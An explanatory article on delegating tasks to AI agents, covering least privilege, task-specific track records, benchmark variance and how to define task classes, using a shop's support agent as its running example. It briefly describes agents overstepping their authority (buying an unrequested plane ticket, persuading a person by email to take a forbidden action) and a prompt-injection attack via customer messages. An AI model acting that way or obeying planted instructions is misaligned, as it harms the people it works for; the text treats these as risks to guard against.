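# Deciding whether to trust an AI agent with a task: least privilege and task-specific track records

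## What it means to trust an agent with a task

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. Companies use agents to write software, search archives and answer customers. The *delegator* is whoever gives the agent its task, which can be a person, a company or another piece of software, such as another agent.

Trusting an AI agent with a task resembles hiring a shop clerk, where the employer has to judge whether the clerk can do the job and decide which keys to hand over. The obvious evidence of whether an agent can do a task is how it has done on tasks of the same kind. For deciding what access to give it, computer security has an old rule, the principle of *least privilege*, under which a program or user should have only the permissions its job requires.

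### From answering to acting

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes software around the model and supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, for instance by querying a database, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another request or a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model calling tools in a loop on a person's behalf. Because the model can reach the database only through the software, the developer can make the software refuse some requests, whatever the model produces.

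A chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy can do harm, but a person has to act on the mistake before any money moves. An agent with a refund tool can issue the refund itself. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have prevented this by training a more reliable model, the company that deployed the agent by requiring approval for purchases, or the user by not giving the agent authority to buy things. Better training would have improved the agent's shopping, while an approval step would have stopped the purchase even without that improvement.

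Long tasks are riskier because an agent often has to get a whole sequence of actions right, and rare errors compound. If a task needs all $n$ steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, then the task succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and six steps, that is about 94%, so a shop with 1,000 such tasks a day would see about 59 failures. Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because they sometimes fix their own mistakes, and sometimes one early misreading spoils everything after it.

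An agent also reads text that strangers wrote. A customer's message enters the same stream of text as the shop's instructions, so a customer can plant an instruction in it. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, training gives only a statistical guarantee. If a check blocks 99% of improper requests, an attacker can still look for the 1% it misses.

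### A support agent with three tools

An online shop might put an agent in charge of its customer messages and give it tools to look up orders, issue refunds, and delete the accounts of customers who want to leave and have their data erased. Most messages, such as questions about where a parcel is, need only the lookup tool. Some end in a refund, and a few ask for deletion.

The shop can't sensibly give a single yes or no answer to whether the agent is trustworthy, because the harm from a mistake depends on the task. If the agent looks up the wrong order, the customer will usually write back and the agent can look again, but a second lookup can't undo the harm if the first one showed the customer somebody else's address. A wrong refund costs the shop up to the price of the order, and the shop may notice the error in its books at the end of the month. If the agent deletes the wrong account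 and the shop has no backup, the shop can't recover the account.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, lists the features of a task that matter when deciding whether to trust an agent with it. These include how severe the consequences of failure are, how easily someone can check the result, how much sensitive context the task exposes, and whether anyone can undo it. The paper calls for tighter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email.

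The tasks also differ in difficulty. Finding an order mostly means matching a number. For a refund, the agent has to apply a policy to the customer's account of what happened and judge, for example, whether the parcel arrived broken or the customer dropped it. Before a deletion, somebody has to verify who is asking. An agent could be excellent at lookups and poor at the rest. And if the shop switches to a different model next month, what it learned about the old one may no longer apply.

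An agent's *capability* is what it can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Its *reliability* is how consistently it does a task correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, under stated conditions. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount but attaches another customer's invoice to its reply has not done the task reliably. A successful demonstration establishes capability but is very weak evidence of reliability.

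A *permission* is an operation that an agent is able to carry out on a resource, within any limits on amount, time or data. "Issue refunds" is one permission, and "issue refunds of up to €50 on orders from the last 30 days" is a much narrower one. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids it to delete accounts without a request does not remove a permission. It changes what the agent is likely to do, whereas disconnecting the deletion tool changes what the agent can do. (Readers who go on to the security literature will meet "capability" there in another sense, as an unforgeable ticket that grants access to something. That has nothing to do with competence.)

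A *configuration* is the exact combination of model, instructions, tools and surrounding software that does the work. A *task class* is a set of tasks similar enough that success on some is evidence about success on the others. Refunds for parcels damaged in the post might form one class, but disputes over suspected fraud probably don't belong in it. A *track record* is a log of one configuration's attempts at one task class, including the total number of attempts, their outcomes and any human interventions. If the shop knows only that its agent has issued 400 correct refunds, it doesn't yet have a track record, because it also needs to know how many refunds the agent attempted and how often staff stepped in.

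### Trust and reputation

A track record is evidence about an agent, but a delegator still has to decide what to do with it. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. *Reputation* is a public, verifiable history of an agent's past actions, which others use to predict how it will behave. *Trust* is private to each delegator and depends on the context in which that delegator has to decide.

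The DeepMind paper defines trust in two ways. It is the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can carry out a task within its explicit constraints and implicit intent, and it is also a threshold that the delegator sets and the agent has to meet. Suppose the shop believes, on good evidence, that its agent picks the right customer account 99% of the time. That may be enough for lookups, but it means that one in every hundred deletions hits the wrong customer, which the shop may find intolerable. The shop's belief about the agent is the same in both cases, but its threshold is higher for deletions. So an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short for a high-stakes task, as the paper says, even if that reputation is accurate.

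An agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A support agent that passes every awkward refund to a human colleague may be right to do so, but its spotless record then doesn't show how well it would handle those refunds. Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each attesting to a specific skill.

Much of their paper is about future open markets where agents bid for work from strangers. The shop can keep its own logs, so it doesn't need to rely on a public ledger. But it starts with less evidence, because even if the agent's model is well known, it has no track record with these instructions and these three tools. Asking the agent how confident it is won't provide that evidence, since current models tend to be overconfident.

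### Where the two criteria come from

Least privilege is much older than language models. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) lists it by name among nine design principles for Multics, a system that let many people share one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic statement, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's primary reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the rule is useful even where nobody is attacking. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

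Saltzer and Schroeder's paper opens with the example of an airline. A reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation clerk, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The limit follows from the reservation clerk's job, and nothing in the example suggests that he is dishonest or bad at it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and took a violation as a sign of possible trouble that calls for careful review.

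Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that people who deploy agents should adopt the 1975 principles more or less unchanged, and that any extra right an action requires should lapse when the action ends. These principles are somewhat harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. The app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and an analyst can check the list against the code, whereas the agent's purpose depends on a task described in a sentence.

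Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. The support agent's needs also change with each request. For a message about a broken parcel, it needs the lookup tool and perhaps the refund tool, but if the shop connected all three tools on the first day, it can also use the deletion tool when handling any message. Working out the smallest set of permissions a task needs is therefore harder than the 1975 wording suggests.

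Besides limits on access, OpenAI's white paper covers the other criterion, whether the agent does the task well. Shavit and colleagues asked deployers or users to assess whether an agent can do the intended task reliably across the conditions they expect. One method is to test each part of the task separately. An early deployer building an agent to troubleshoot cloud services split the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote a test for each. Where a deployer can't test every part, they suggest starting with high-risk actions such as financial transactions. But an agent that passes on every part may still fail to chain them together, and Shavit and colleagues found few better solutions than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

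Shavit and colleagues next recommended constraining what the agent can do. Deployers should block some actions entirely and require a person's approval for others, such as a large and irreversible payment. They acknowledged two difficulties. People who have to approve many actions in a short time stop considering each one properly, and an agent that cannot take a forbidden action might email a person and persuade them to take it. Still, they advised deployers to rely on measures like human approval while methods for testing agents remain immature. They left open how far the need for approval should depend on an agent's measured reliability at the task, a question that connects the two criteria.

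Since then, the criterion about access has gained official backing. A scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026, with contributors from governments, universities and AI companies in 13 countries, led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege, which here means that an agent's access should change with the task and any increase needs explicit authorisation. Regulators in Singapore and China also recommend least privilege for agents, though none of this is binding law yet. There is less agreement on measuring whether an agent does its job. Testing an agent before release is fourth on the Singapore list, and the contributors found fewer established techniques for it.

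### Three questions for the delegator

For each kind of task it might hand over, the shop has to ask whether this configuration of the agent does it well, what access the task requires, and what the agent's past work shows.

An agent may handle a shop's refunds better than the staff did but also have a tool for deleting customer accounts, which no refund requires. Its skill may make wrongful deletions rare, but a mistake or a planted instruction could still cause one, and the shop gains nothing by taking that risk. If the shop disconnects the deletion tool and caps each refund at €50, no single refund can cost it much. However, the agent can still repeatedly refund the wrong orders and reject valid claims without exceeding its permissions.

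The question about past work overlaps with the one about competence, since a track record is the best evidence of competence the shop is likely to get. But the shop can test the agent on invented messages before it has a track record, and needs the track record later to find out whether the test results hold up with real customers. A clean track record also doesn't settle what the agent should have access to. A year without a wrongful deletion could mean that the agent was careful, or that no message that year gave it reason to delete anything.

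## Why capability has to be judged by class of task

A support agent's overall success rate, which a shop can easily compute from its logs, is a poor guide to whether the agent should issue refunds. This is because an agent's success rate differs between classes of task, those differences vary from agent to agent, and the delegator bears the failures in the class it delegates, whatever the agent's average across classes.

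If success rates differ between look-ups and refunds, and only failed refunds hurt the shop, the overall average is useless for forecasting failed refunds, whether or not agents differ from each other. If every agent's success rate fell by the same amount from look-ups to refunds, the shop could test a new agent on look-ups, which are cheap and plentiful, and subtract the known drop. This shortcut fails if the drop varies between agents. Whether it does is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about "general capability" depends on the answer.

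### What an overall average hides

Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 tasks:

| Task class | Tasks | Errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-ups | 970 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Refunds | 30 | 9 | 70% |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 14 | 98.6% |

The overall success rate is an average of the rates for the two classes, weighted by how often each class occurs: 0.97 × 99.5% + 0.03 × 70%. Refunds barely affect it because they are only 3% of the tasks, although they account for 9 of the 14 errors. If the shop gives the agent another 200 refunds, it would expect about 3 failures based on the overall rate, but 60 based on the refund rate. Thirty refunds are a small sample, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for the refund success rate runs from about 51% to 85%. Even at 85%, the shop should expect about 30 failures.

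The overall figure can also change when the agent hasn't. If a courier has a bad month and refunds rise to 20% of messages, overall success drops to 93.6%, even though the agent is as good at each class as before. The figure can also make the wrong agent look better. Suppose a rival makes 20 errors on the same 970 look-ups and one error on the same 30 refunds. Its overall success rate is 97.9%, slightly lower than the first agent's, but it gets 97% of refunds right.

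Averages hide differences of this size in real measurements too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and also through three *scaffolds*, the software around a model that manages its steps and tools. One scaffold had several copies of the model work on each question. Averaged over the benchmarks, it lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes within 2 points as equivalent to no change. But the rate fell by 7.6 points on the bias benchmark and rose by 4.1 on truthfulness. For a company screening job applicants, the gain on truthfulness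 would do little to make up for the drop on bias.

### Testing whether agents have different strengths

The standard tool for testing the premise that agents differ from each other is *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour. It starts from a table of results, with agents as rows and tasks as columns, and splits the variation in the scores into parts:

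$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{agent}} + \sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{agent}\times\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$$

The agent term measures how much agents differ in their average results over all tasks, and the task term measures how much tasks differ in difficulty across all agents. The *interaction*, agent × task, measures how far an agent's result on a particular task departs from what its general strength and the task's difficulty would predict. The residual is whatever remains, including luck.

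The shop's two agents show what an interaction looks like. The rival trails the first agent by about 1.5 points on look-ups. With no interaction it would trail by about as much on refunds and get roughly 68% of them right, whereas it actually gets 97%. If the interaction term were zero for all agents and classes, the shortcut would work. (Statisticians usually do this arithmetic on log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100.)

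Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of agent results that researchers at Princeton maintain. They analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models, run through 13 scaffolds, on nine benchmarks that range from web browsing and programming to airline customer service. Gringras ran a similar analysis on the 60,112 scored answers in the safety study. The main shares of variation were:

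| Source of variation | Agent leaderboard | Safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9% | 15.1% |
| Individual task within a benchmark | 29.7% | not separated |
| Model | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Model × individual task | 4.0% | not separated |
| Residual | 16.8% | 77.6% |

Most of what the table leaves out concerns scaffolds. The two columns are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Hardy and colleagues measured variation in log-odds, while Gringras measured it in single safe-or-unsafe answers, where chance accounts for far more of the variation.

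On the agent leaderboard, the benchmark and the individual task together account for about 60% of the variation in success, and the model accounts for about 3%. How often an agent succeeds therefore depends far more on the task than on which of these models it uses. This is strong evidence for the widely accepted view that success rates differ between classes of task.

The evidence that agents have different strengths is weaker but still fairly good. In the safety data, the interaction between model and benchmark is larger than the model's general effect, so which model looks safest depends on what the benchmark measures. On the agent leaderboard, the interaction is about half as large as the general effect, so stronger models tend to be stronger across benchmarks, with real exceptions.

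The leaderboard estimates also indicate roughly how large the exceptions are. Hardy and colleagues put the typical size of a model's benchmark-specific advantage or disadvantage at 0.52 in log-odds. Suppose an agent's general strength and the difficulty of refunds both point to a success rate of 70%. A shift of that size would put the true rate at about 58% or 80%. The 0.52 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.80. At the low end, the shift is only two or three percentage points, and the shortcut would be nearly good enough. At the high end, the true rate would be about 51% or 84%.

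Models' relative performance varies more with the individual task than with the benchmark, so a single benchmark may be too broad to count as one class of task.

Gringras also calculated a reliability coefficient for a single combined safety score. A coefficient near 1 would mean that the ranking of models would stay much the same with other comparable benchmarks, and one near 0 that it mostly reflects the particular benchmarks used. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the combined score is worthless or fairly good. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to deploy on the combined score, but adds that the result doesn't prove its reliability is zero.

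Collecting more of the same data wouldn't help much with this uncertainty. In the formula that Hardy and colleagues use to rank models across benchmarks, the model × benchmark term shrinks only as the evaluator adds benchmarks, so adding tasks to an existing benchmark doesn't reduce it. Another million look-ups would let the shop estimate the look-up rate to several decimal places but would reveal almost nothing about what is peculiar to refunds.

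### Reversed rankings

The interaction between agent and task can be large even if the same agent is best on every task, because its lead can be much bigger on some tasks than on others. A delegator choosing between agents cares most about the tasks where the ranking changes.

Hardy and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how each pair of benchmarks ranked models. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The highest value was 0.59, between a benchmark of scientific data analysis and the airline customer-service benchmark, which means that they put about four in five pairs in the same order. Between airline customer service and a benchmark of fixing software bugs, τ was 0.02, so choosing a customer-service agent by its programming rank would have worked about as well as choosing at random. The lowest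 value was −0.40, between bug-fixing and time-consuming web searches, where the benchmarks put roughly 70% of pairs in opposite orders.

These values probably overstate the reversals. The data includes only 33 tasks from the web-search benchmark and 50 from the bug-fixing one, so chance distorts both rankings. Not every model attempted every benchmark, and scaffolds differed between benchmarks.

The software around the model can also produce a reversal. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate model call, and combines the answers in a final call. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of safe answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The splitting step had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the smaller questions, so the test was no longer the same. A seemingly minor technical change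 can thus help one agent and harm another on the same class of task, which is a good reason to attach a track record to a whole configuration.

### The case for a single general score

The best objection to judging capability by class of task is that models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, and the exceptions are small by comparison. One well-designed score might therefore capture most of what a buyer needs to know.

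Ho, Denain and colleagues built such a score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. They gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Although the formula uses only one number per model, it explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

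Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores one underlying factor could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a code-writing test and a test of hard general knowledge.

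In the most demanding test, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), Zhu checked whether a general score predicts results that were used in neither the score nor the fitting. The data were 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. (A configuration here is a model at one reasoning setting, which is narrower than the term's meaning for an agent.) Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variation. Zhu then held out, one at a time, four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, two of them from the τ-bench family of simulated customer-service tasks. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores. A summary with three factors explained 81%, so tracking several abilities added only four percentage points.

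The objection is right that general strength exists and carries over to work resembling customer service. New models keep beating old ones at nearly everything, which would be hard to explain otherwise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared two older OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 39.6, 31.0 and 37.6 points on the three levels. The gain was large at every level, and nothing about it suggests that GPT-5 was specialized.

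But the percentages depend heavily on which models are in the table. Ho and colleagues included models from Claude 2.0, with a capability of 1.40 on their scale, to GPT-5, with 2.65, and a general score is almost bound to explain much of the variation across so wide a range. The ten best models at the time lay within about 0.2 units of one another. A shop is usually choosing among those ten, so specific differences matter more than general ones. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half the variance in the leading factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval around the reduction included no change.

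The formula of Ho and colleagues also can't represent a case where one model beats another on some benchmarks and loses to it on others. The curve rises with capability on every benchmark, so a model with a higher $C_m$ has a higher predicted score on all of them, and a reversed ranking can appear only as an error in the predictions. Several Claude models scored above prediction on a programming benchmark and below it on GeoBench, which tests work with images as well as text, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that the companies had optimised for different things. They acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity.

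### Rankings and failure rates

Even if the objection were entirely correct, and agents kept the same order on every class of task, the shop would know which agent was best at refunds but not how often that agent got them wrong. Three agents with success rates of 99%, 98% and 97% have the same ranking as three with 70%, 60% and 50%, but the shop might delegate refunds to any of the first three and none of the second.

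Studies of a general factor can't show how often an agent succeeds at a given class of task. Zhu rescales each benchmark before the analysis so that the average score is zero and the spread is one. This is sensible because the benchmarks use different units, but it removes the information about how hard each benchmark is. Even if one factor explained all the remaining variation, every agent in the table could still succeed at 99% of look-ups and fail at a third of refunds.

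GAIA shows the same thing with real scores. GPT-5 outranked GPT-4o on all three levels, as a believer in general capability would predict. On the hardest level its success rate was 44.2%, so a delegator who picked the better model for those questions would still have got wrong answers more than half the time. Consistency varied with difficulty as well. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question 64 times and calculated what fraction of the variation came from differences between questions, as opposed to different results on the same question. For GPT-5 the fraction was 0.75 to 0.77 on the two easier levels and 0.63 on the hardest. For GPT-4o it fell to 0.30 on the hardest, so about 70% of the variation there came from the agent succeeding on one run and failing on another. (The fraction also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, so it is not a pure measure of the agent's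 consistency.)

Generalizability theory has separate coefficients for the two jobs. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of those tasks affects both and cancels out of the comparison. The coefficient for rankings therefore ignores it. The coefficient for absolute scores has to include it, because a harder set of tasks can push an agent below a fixed threshold without changing its rank. In simplified form, with $n$ tasks and one scaffold,

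$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}} + \big(\sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{agent}\times\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}\big)/n}$$

The coefficient for rankings omits $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ from the denominator, so $\Phi$ can never exceed it. The gap was large on the agent leaderboard, where task difficulty varies enormously. Hardy and colleagues found absolute reliability lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and near zero on several, even where extra tasks made the ranking more dependable. They conclude that none of these benchmarks gives a reliable absolute score, partly because they wanted scores that would hold for a model in any scaffold. Testing one fixed configuration removes the error that comes from varying the scaffold, and testing on a narrow class of tasks should also reduce the variation in difficulty.

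The formula of Ho and colleagues includes difficulty, so it could predict the success rate on refunds of any agent whose capability is known, provided the shop had the right values of $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ for refunds. To estimate those values, the shop would need to run a good number of other models on its own refunds, with its own policy and tools. That might be worthwhile for a platform that serves thousands of shops, but a single shop would find it easier to test the agent it means to use. When refunds are scarce, statistical methods can use some information from similar classes of task, but they still need a few refunds.

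### When a general score is useful

A general score is most useful when an agent has no track record. When a new model comes out, the shop hasn't yet seen it handle any refunds, and a score built from many benchmarks is much better than nothing. When Zhu used the average of other benchmarks to predict held-out scores, the typical error was just under half a standard deviation. That is accurate enough for the shop to drop weak candidates from a long list and decide which of the others to try.

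How a general score is calculated affects how well it predicts rankings on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues calculated a score for each model that adjusted for the scaffolds and benchmarks it was tested with, then checked it against four benchmarks left out of the calculation. Its average agreement with the rankings on those benchmarks was τ = 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple mean of the leaderboard's scores. On an outside customer-service benchmark, τ was 0.87, even after they removed the leaderboard's own customer-service results. This is the most encouraging result for a shop that wants to pick a support agent from general evidence, but it rests on six models, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.98.

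Hardy and colleagues also project that spreading a fixed number of test tasks over the nine benchmarks, instead of using only one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. That ranking is useful to an AI company choosing a default model for customers with many kinds of jobs, because the work it is delegating is close to an average over many classes of task.

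When a shop choosing an agent to handle refunds has narrowed the options to two or three strong agents released around the same time, their general scores will often be too close to separate them. Even an agent with a clearly higher score could fail at 30% of refunds. At that stage, a trial on a few dozen of the shop's own past refunds, with staff checking every result, is more useful than a more precise general score.

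## How to draw the boundaries of a task class

Before a shop tests an agent on a few dozen past refunds, it has to decide which refunds resemble the ones it expects. Suppose a customer in Germany then asks for €180 back for glassware that arrived broken in December. The request belongs to the class of all refunds and to the classes of breakages, refunds above €100, messages in German and messages from the Christmas rush. The agent may have a different success rate in each class, and the shop can't tell from the message which rate to use as the forecast. Philosophers and statisticians call this the *reference class problem*.

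A broad class can hide differences between tasks, as the average over look-ups and refunds did, but a narrow class has too few cases to give a reliable success rate. If the shop divides 30 refunds by three reasons, two languages and two price bands, it gets twelve classes with an average of 2.5 refunds each. In a class with two refunds, one failure lowers the success rate from 100% to 50%.

The shop can't avoid the problem by ignoring the counts and asking an experienced manager for an estimate. The manager also has to treat some refunds as similar to the new one, and the estimate depends on which ones. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main views of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem, which people usually associate with the view that probabilities are frequencies.

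### A test for whether two tasks belong together

A workable test is that two tasks share a class if success on one should change the forecast for the other by nearly as much as a repeat of the same task would. Let $A$ and $B$ stand for success on the two tasks, and $B'$ for success on an earlier, separate attempt at the second task. The tasks belong together if the ratio

$$r = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B)}{P(B \mid B') - P(B)}$$

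is close to 1.

Suppose the shop gives a new agent a 70% chance of getting a broken-parcel refund right, and is about as confident in that estimate as if it had seen 7 successes in 10 attempts. One more correct broken-parcel refund would make that 8 in 11 and raise the forecast by 2.7 points. If the shop thinks a correct refund for a lost parcel should raise the same forecast by 2.5 points, $r$ is about 0.9 and the two kinds of refund can share a class. If a correct order look-up should raise it by only 0.1 points, $r$ is about 0.04 and look-ups belong in a different class.

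How close to 1 is close enough depends on how much data the shop has. With 30 refunds, chance causes more error than a slightly mixed class does, so the shop should tolerate some mixing. It has enough data to split the class if it has 3,000.

The shop also needs to know which class a message belongs to before the agent starts. "Refunds that turn out to be complicated" might have a very consistent failure rate, but the shop can't use that class to decide whether to hand over a message it hasn't dealt with yet.

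### What predicts failure and what sets its cost

Nobody can calculate $r$ for every pair of tasks, so in practice the shop has to judge by their features. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task. They don't separate the ones that make failure more likely from the ones that make it more expensive, but a delegator drawing boundaries should:

| Characteristic | Example in the shop | Mainly affects |
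|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A refund on an order with five items and a voucher | Chance of failure |
| Uncertainty | A complaint that doesn't say what went wrong | Chance of failure |
| Duration | A dispute that runs over several days | Chance of failure |
| Resource requirements | The tools and data that the agent needs | Chance of failure |
| Constraints | The rules in the refund policy | Chance of failure |
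| Subjectivity | A goodwill refund that the policy doesn't require | Chance of failure |
| Contextuality | How much customer history the agent needs, and how private it is | Both |
| Verifiability | How easily staff can check the result | Both |
| Criticality | The damage from a wrong refund | Cost of failure |
| Reversibility | Whether the shop can restore a deleted account | Cost of failure |
| Cost | The price of running the agent | Neither |

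The boundaries of a task class should depend on the characteristics that predict whether the agent will fail. The characteristics that determine how much harm a failure would do should set the success rate the shop requires within the class. If the shop splits a class by potential harm alone, it has less evidence for each forecast, and the forecasts don't get any better.

People often confuse whether they want to delegate a task with whether an agent can do it well. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of agents. Respondents were more willing to delegate tasks involving communication and travel than those involving mental or physical health, and less willing where they expected automation to reduce their personal fulfilment. Losing fulfilment may be a good reason to keep a task, but it doesn't predict whether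 an agent would fail at it.

The tools and subject matter of a task are usually the best place to start. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's figures from autumn 2026 for agents working for the company's own researchers. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. "AI research" is therefore far too broad to be one class. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so the figures may reflect the choice of tasks as well as the models' ability.

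When staff can't easily verify an agent's work, its mistakes last longer and do more harm. Agents also seem to fail more often at such work. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is easier when software can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added tasks that call for judgment to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The shop should therefore be wary of putting goodwill refunds in the same class as refunds that follow from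 a written rule.

The DeepMind list has no entry for input from untrusted sources. A delegator should add one, because an attacker can choose input to make the agent fail.

### How much a label tells the delegator

Subject labels can be broad or narrow. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each level of detail matters in computer network configuration. Its agents worked on emulated networks of several routers, where they could read the current settings, enter commands, run diagnostics and submit their work. Hidden tests then checked whether the network behaved as the task required.

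The benchmark has 96 task templates, grouped into 16 subcategories and six broad categories such as BGP, a protocol for routing traffic between networks. Liu and colleagues made five instances of each template by changing details such as addresses and router names, but not the goal. They ran the 480 tasks with four models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, for 3,840 runs.

They then split the variation in each agent's scores by level. The broad category accounted for a median of only 5.7% of the variation, subcategory and template together for 37.5%, and differences between instances of the same template for 56.7%. The instance share ranged from 33.0% to 85.7% across agents. Because the benchmark has only six categories, the 5.7% isn't a precise estimate for network tasks in general.

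These shares allow a rough version of the test above, because the correlation between an agent's scores on two tasks is the share of variation that the tasks have in common. For two tasks that share only a category, the correlation is about 0.06, so if the agent beats its average on one, the forecast for the other should rise by only 6% of the difference. For two instances of the same template, the correlation is about 0.43. A repeat of the identical instance would have a correlation at least as high, so $r$ for two tasks that share only a category is at most about 0.13, and they clearly don't belong in one class.

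A label like "network tasks" or "BGP" is therefore a very poor guide to which tasks an agent will get right, and "customer support" is probably no better. Finer labels can only help so much, since more than half of the variation remained among tasks with the same goal and network layout.

Some of that remaining variation may be chance, and some may come from the changed details. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the two because each agent attempted each instance only once. But they did find that the details mattered in some cases. In one run, the agent replaced the network addresses it had been given with its own scheme, and tests that depended on the original addresses failed. They suggest that agents sometimes fall back on patterns familiar from training. Similarly, a shop's agent might apply a standard 30-day return period when the shop allows only 14 days.

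The ranking of agents was much more stable than their scores. Liu and colleagues compared the ranking in each subcategory with the overall ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The median correlation was 0.928. However, the weakest agent passed 4.6% of the tasks and the strongest passed 85.2%, and agents that far apart will keep roughly the same order on almost any set of tasks.

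### Length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so length is an obvious way to divide tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR summarises each model by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the same measure at an 80% success rate.

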